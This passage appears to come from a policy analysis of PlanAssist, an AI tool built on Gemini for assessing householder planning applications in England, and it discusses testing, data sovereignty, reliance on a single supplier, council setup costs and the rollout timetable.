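MHCLG owns most of PlanAssist's code but does not appear to have published it. Publishing it would let other developers check or improve the tool. In an earlier digital planning contract, MHCLG required suppliers' work to be openly licensed where appropriate.

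MHCLG also needs to control the test data. A good test set would contain past applications with the correct measurements, the relevant policies and reasons that experienced officers had agreed on. MHCLG could run Gemini and a rival model on the same cases and see which made fewer serious mistakes. It would need to repeat these tests because AI companies regularly withdraw old models.

The tender required backup AI providers, so replacing Gemini should be possible. MHCLG might not have to leave Google Cloud, since Stotles' *Google Cloud Essentials* describes a public contract for both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models through Google's platform. Developers would still have to retest every agent and probably rewrite some of the agents' instructions. Moving the whole service to another cloud company would take more work because it could also mean rebuilding the hosting, security and logging.

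Google says of Extract that using Gemini on its cloud gives the government a "protected environment" and ensures that data "remains sovereign and secure". It did not define "sovereign", which could mean that the data stays in the UK or that foreign authorities can't access it. The second is much harder for Google to guarantee, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

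PlanAssist reads unredacted files, so before councils use it nationally, MHCLG should publish where it stores and processes those files and who can access them. MHCLG may still have to choose a host for the national service. In June, Google said it could provide the infrastructure for more than 300 authorities "if MHCLG chooses".

### One supplier for the whole country

Many councils would struggle to choose an AI tool by themselves. MHCLG reports that only 17% of councils believe they have the skills and knowledge to identify the right digital planning tools, and it also calls procurement a significant hurdle.

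The need for testing is an even better argument for a national tool. An average authority decides about 480 householder applications a year and refuses around 48, so it would need more than six years to collect the 300 refusals required to show that wrongful approvals are rare. MHCLG can collect them from many councils in weeks, and every council benefits when the developers fix a fault.

If every council used PlanAssist, they would all share its undetected faults. If it misread a national policy and the error affected one householder application in 200, that would be about 760 cases a year. An outage could slow planning departments across the country on the same day.

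A free national tool could also drive out competitors. The government-backed Digital Planning Directory listed 121 suppliers at the end of 2025, but none of the five final bidders was a small or medium-sized company, according to DSIT's award notice. If councils stopped buying other tools, Google would be in a stronger position when the contract came up for renewal.

The best arrangement is probably to test tools nationally and let councils choose between them. MHCLG could run PlanAssist and test competing products on the same unseen cases, then publish the results. Councils would benefit from a large test without all having to use the same software. The data standard should also help, because MHCLG expects it to make planning software cheaper to build and the market easier to enter.

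### What councils have to provide

PlanAssist needs each council's current policies in a form it can search, including the local plan and any separate guidance on extensions. It also needs the date each document came into force and the area it covers. An officer who knows the policies has to check that the tool applies them correctly. For example, a 4-metre limit might apply only to detached houses, with a lower limit for terraces.

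The tender requires the supplier to connect PlanAssist to local ways of working, train staff and support them while they get used to it. Officers still have to attend the training, and each council should test the tool on some of its own past cases.

If all this takes 400 hours of staff time, an invented figure, the average authority would recover the time as follows:

| Time saved per application | Applications needed to recover 400 hours | Time needed at 480 applications a year |
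|---|---|---|
| 2.9 hours | 138 | 3–4 months |
| 30.5 minutes | 787 | 20 months |
| 15.8 minutes | 1,519 | Just over 3 years |

The first row uses the 58% saving in the five-hour example, and the other two use the estimates of what AI adds to PlanX and BOPS. A council with half as many applications would take twice as long to recover the same 400 hours. Small councils would therefore benefit most from help setting up the tool.

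Councils that merge during local government reorganisation will have extra work. A 2019 reorganisation left duplicate application references, which could link a house to the wrong planning history unless someone corrects them.

The end of 2027 is therefore an ambitious date. Hall's original timetable had the tool in production by April 2027 and the rollout complete a year later, but the contract started about three and a half months late. If the later stages slip by as much, the rollout will finish around August 2028, when the initial contract ends. Adding the remaining 302 authorities over 12 months would mean about 25 a month. The government could still offer PlanAssist to every council by the end of 2027, but many would probably not be using it by then.

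### Councils that decline

The government has promised to offer PlanAssist to councils but has not announced any plan to make them use it. A council that declines can keep assessing applications by hand or buy another tool. Its residents would have the same rights, and the same eight-week limit would apply.

The council would still have to follow the data standard. Section 87 of the 2023 Act could also let ministers require councils to use approved software, but that power was not in force in July 2026. Pressure is more likely to come from residents if neighbouring councils start deciding applications in four weeks.

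Some councils will have good reasons to wait before adopting PlanAssist. A council with few applications may save too little time to justify setting it up, and one with most of its tree preservation orders still on paper would do better to start with Extract.
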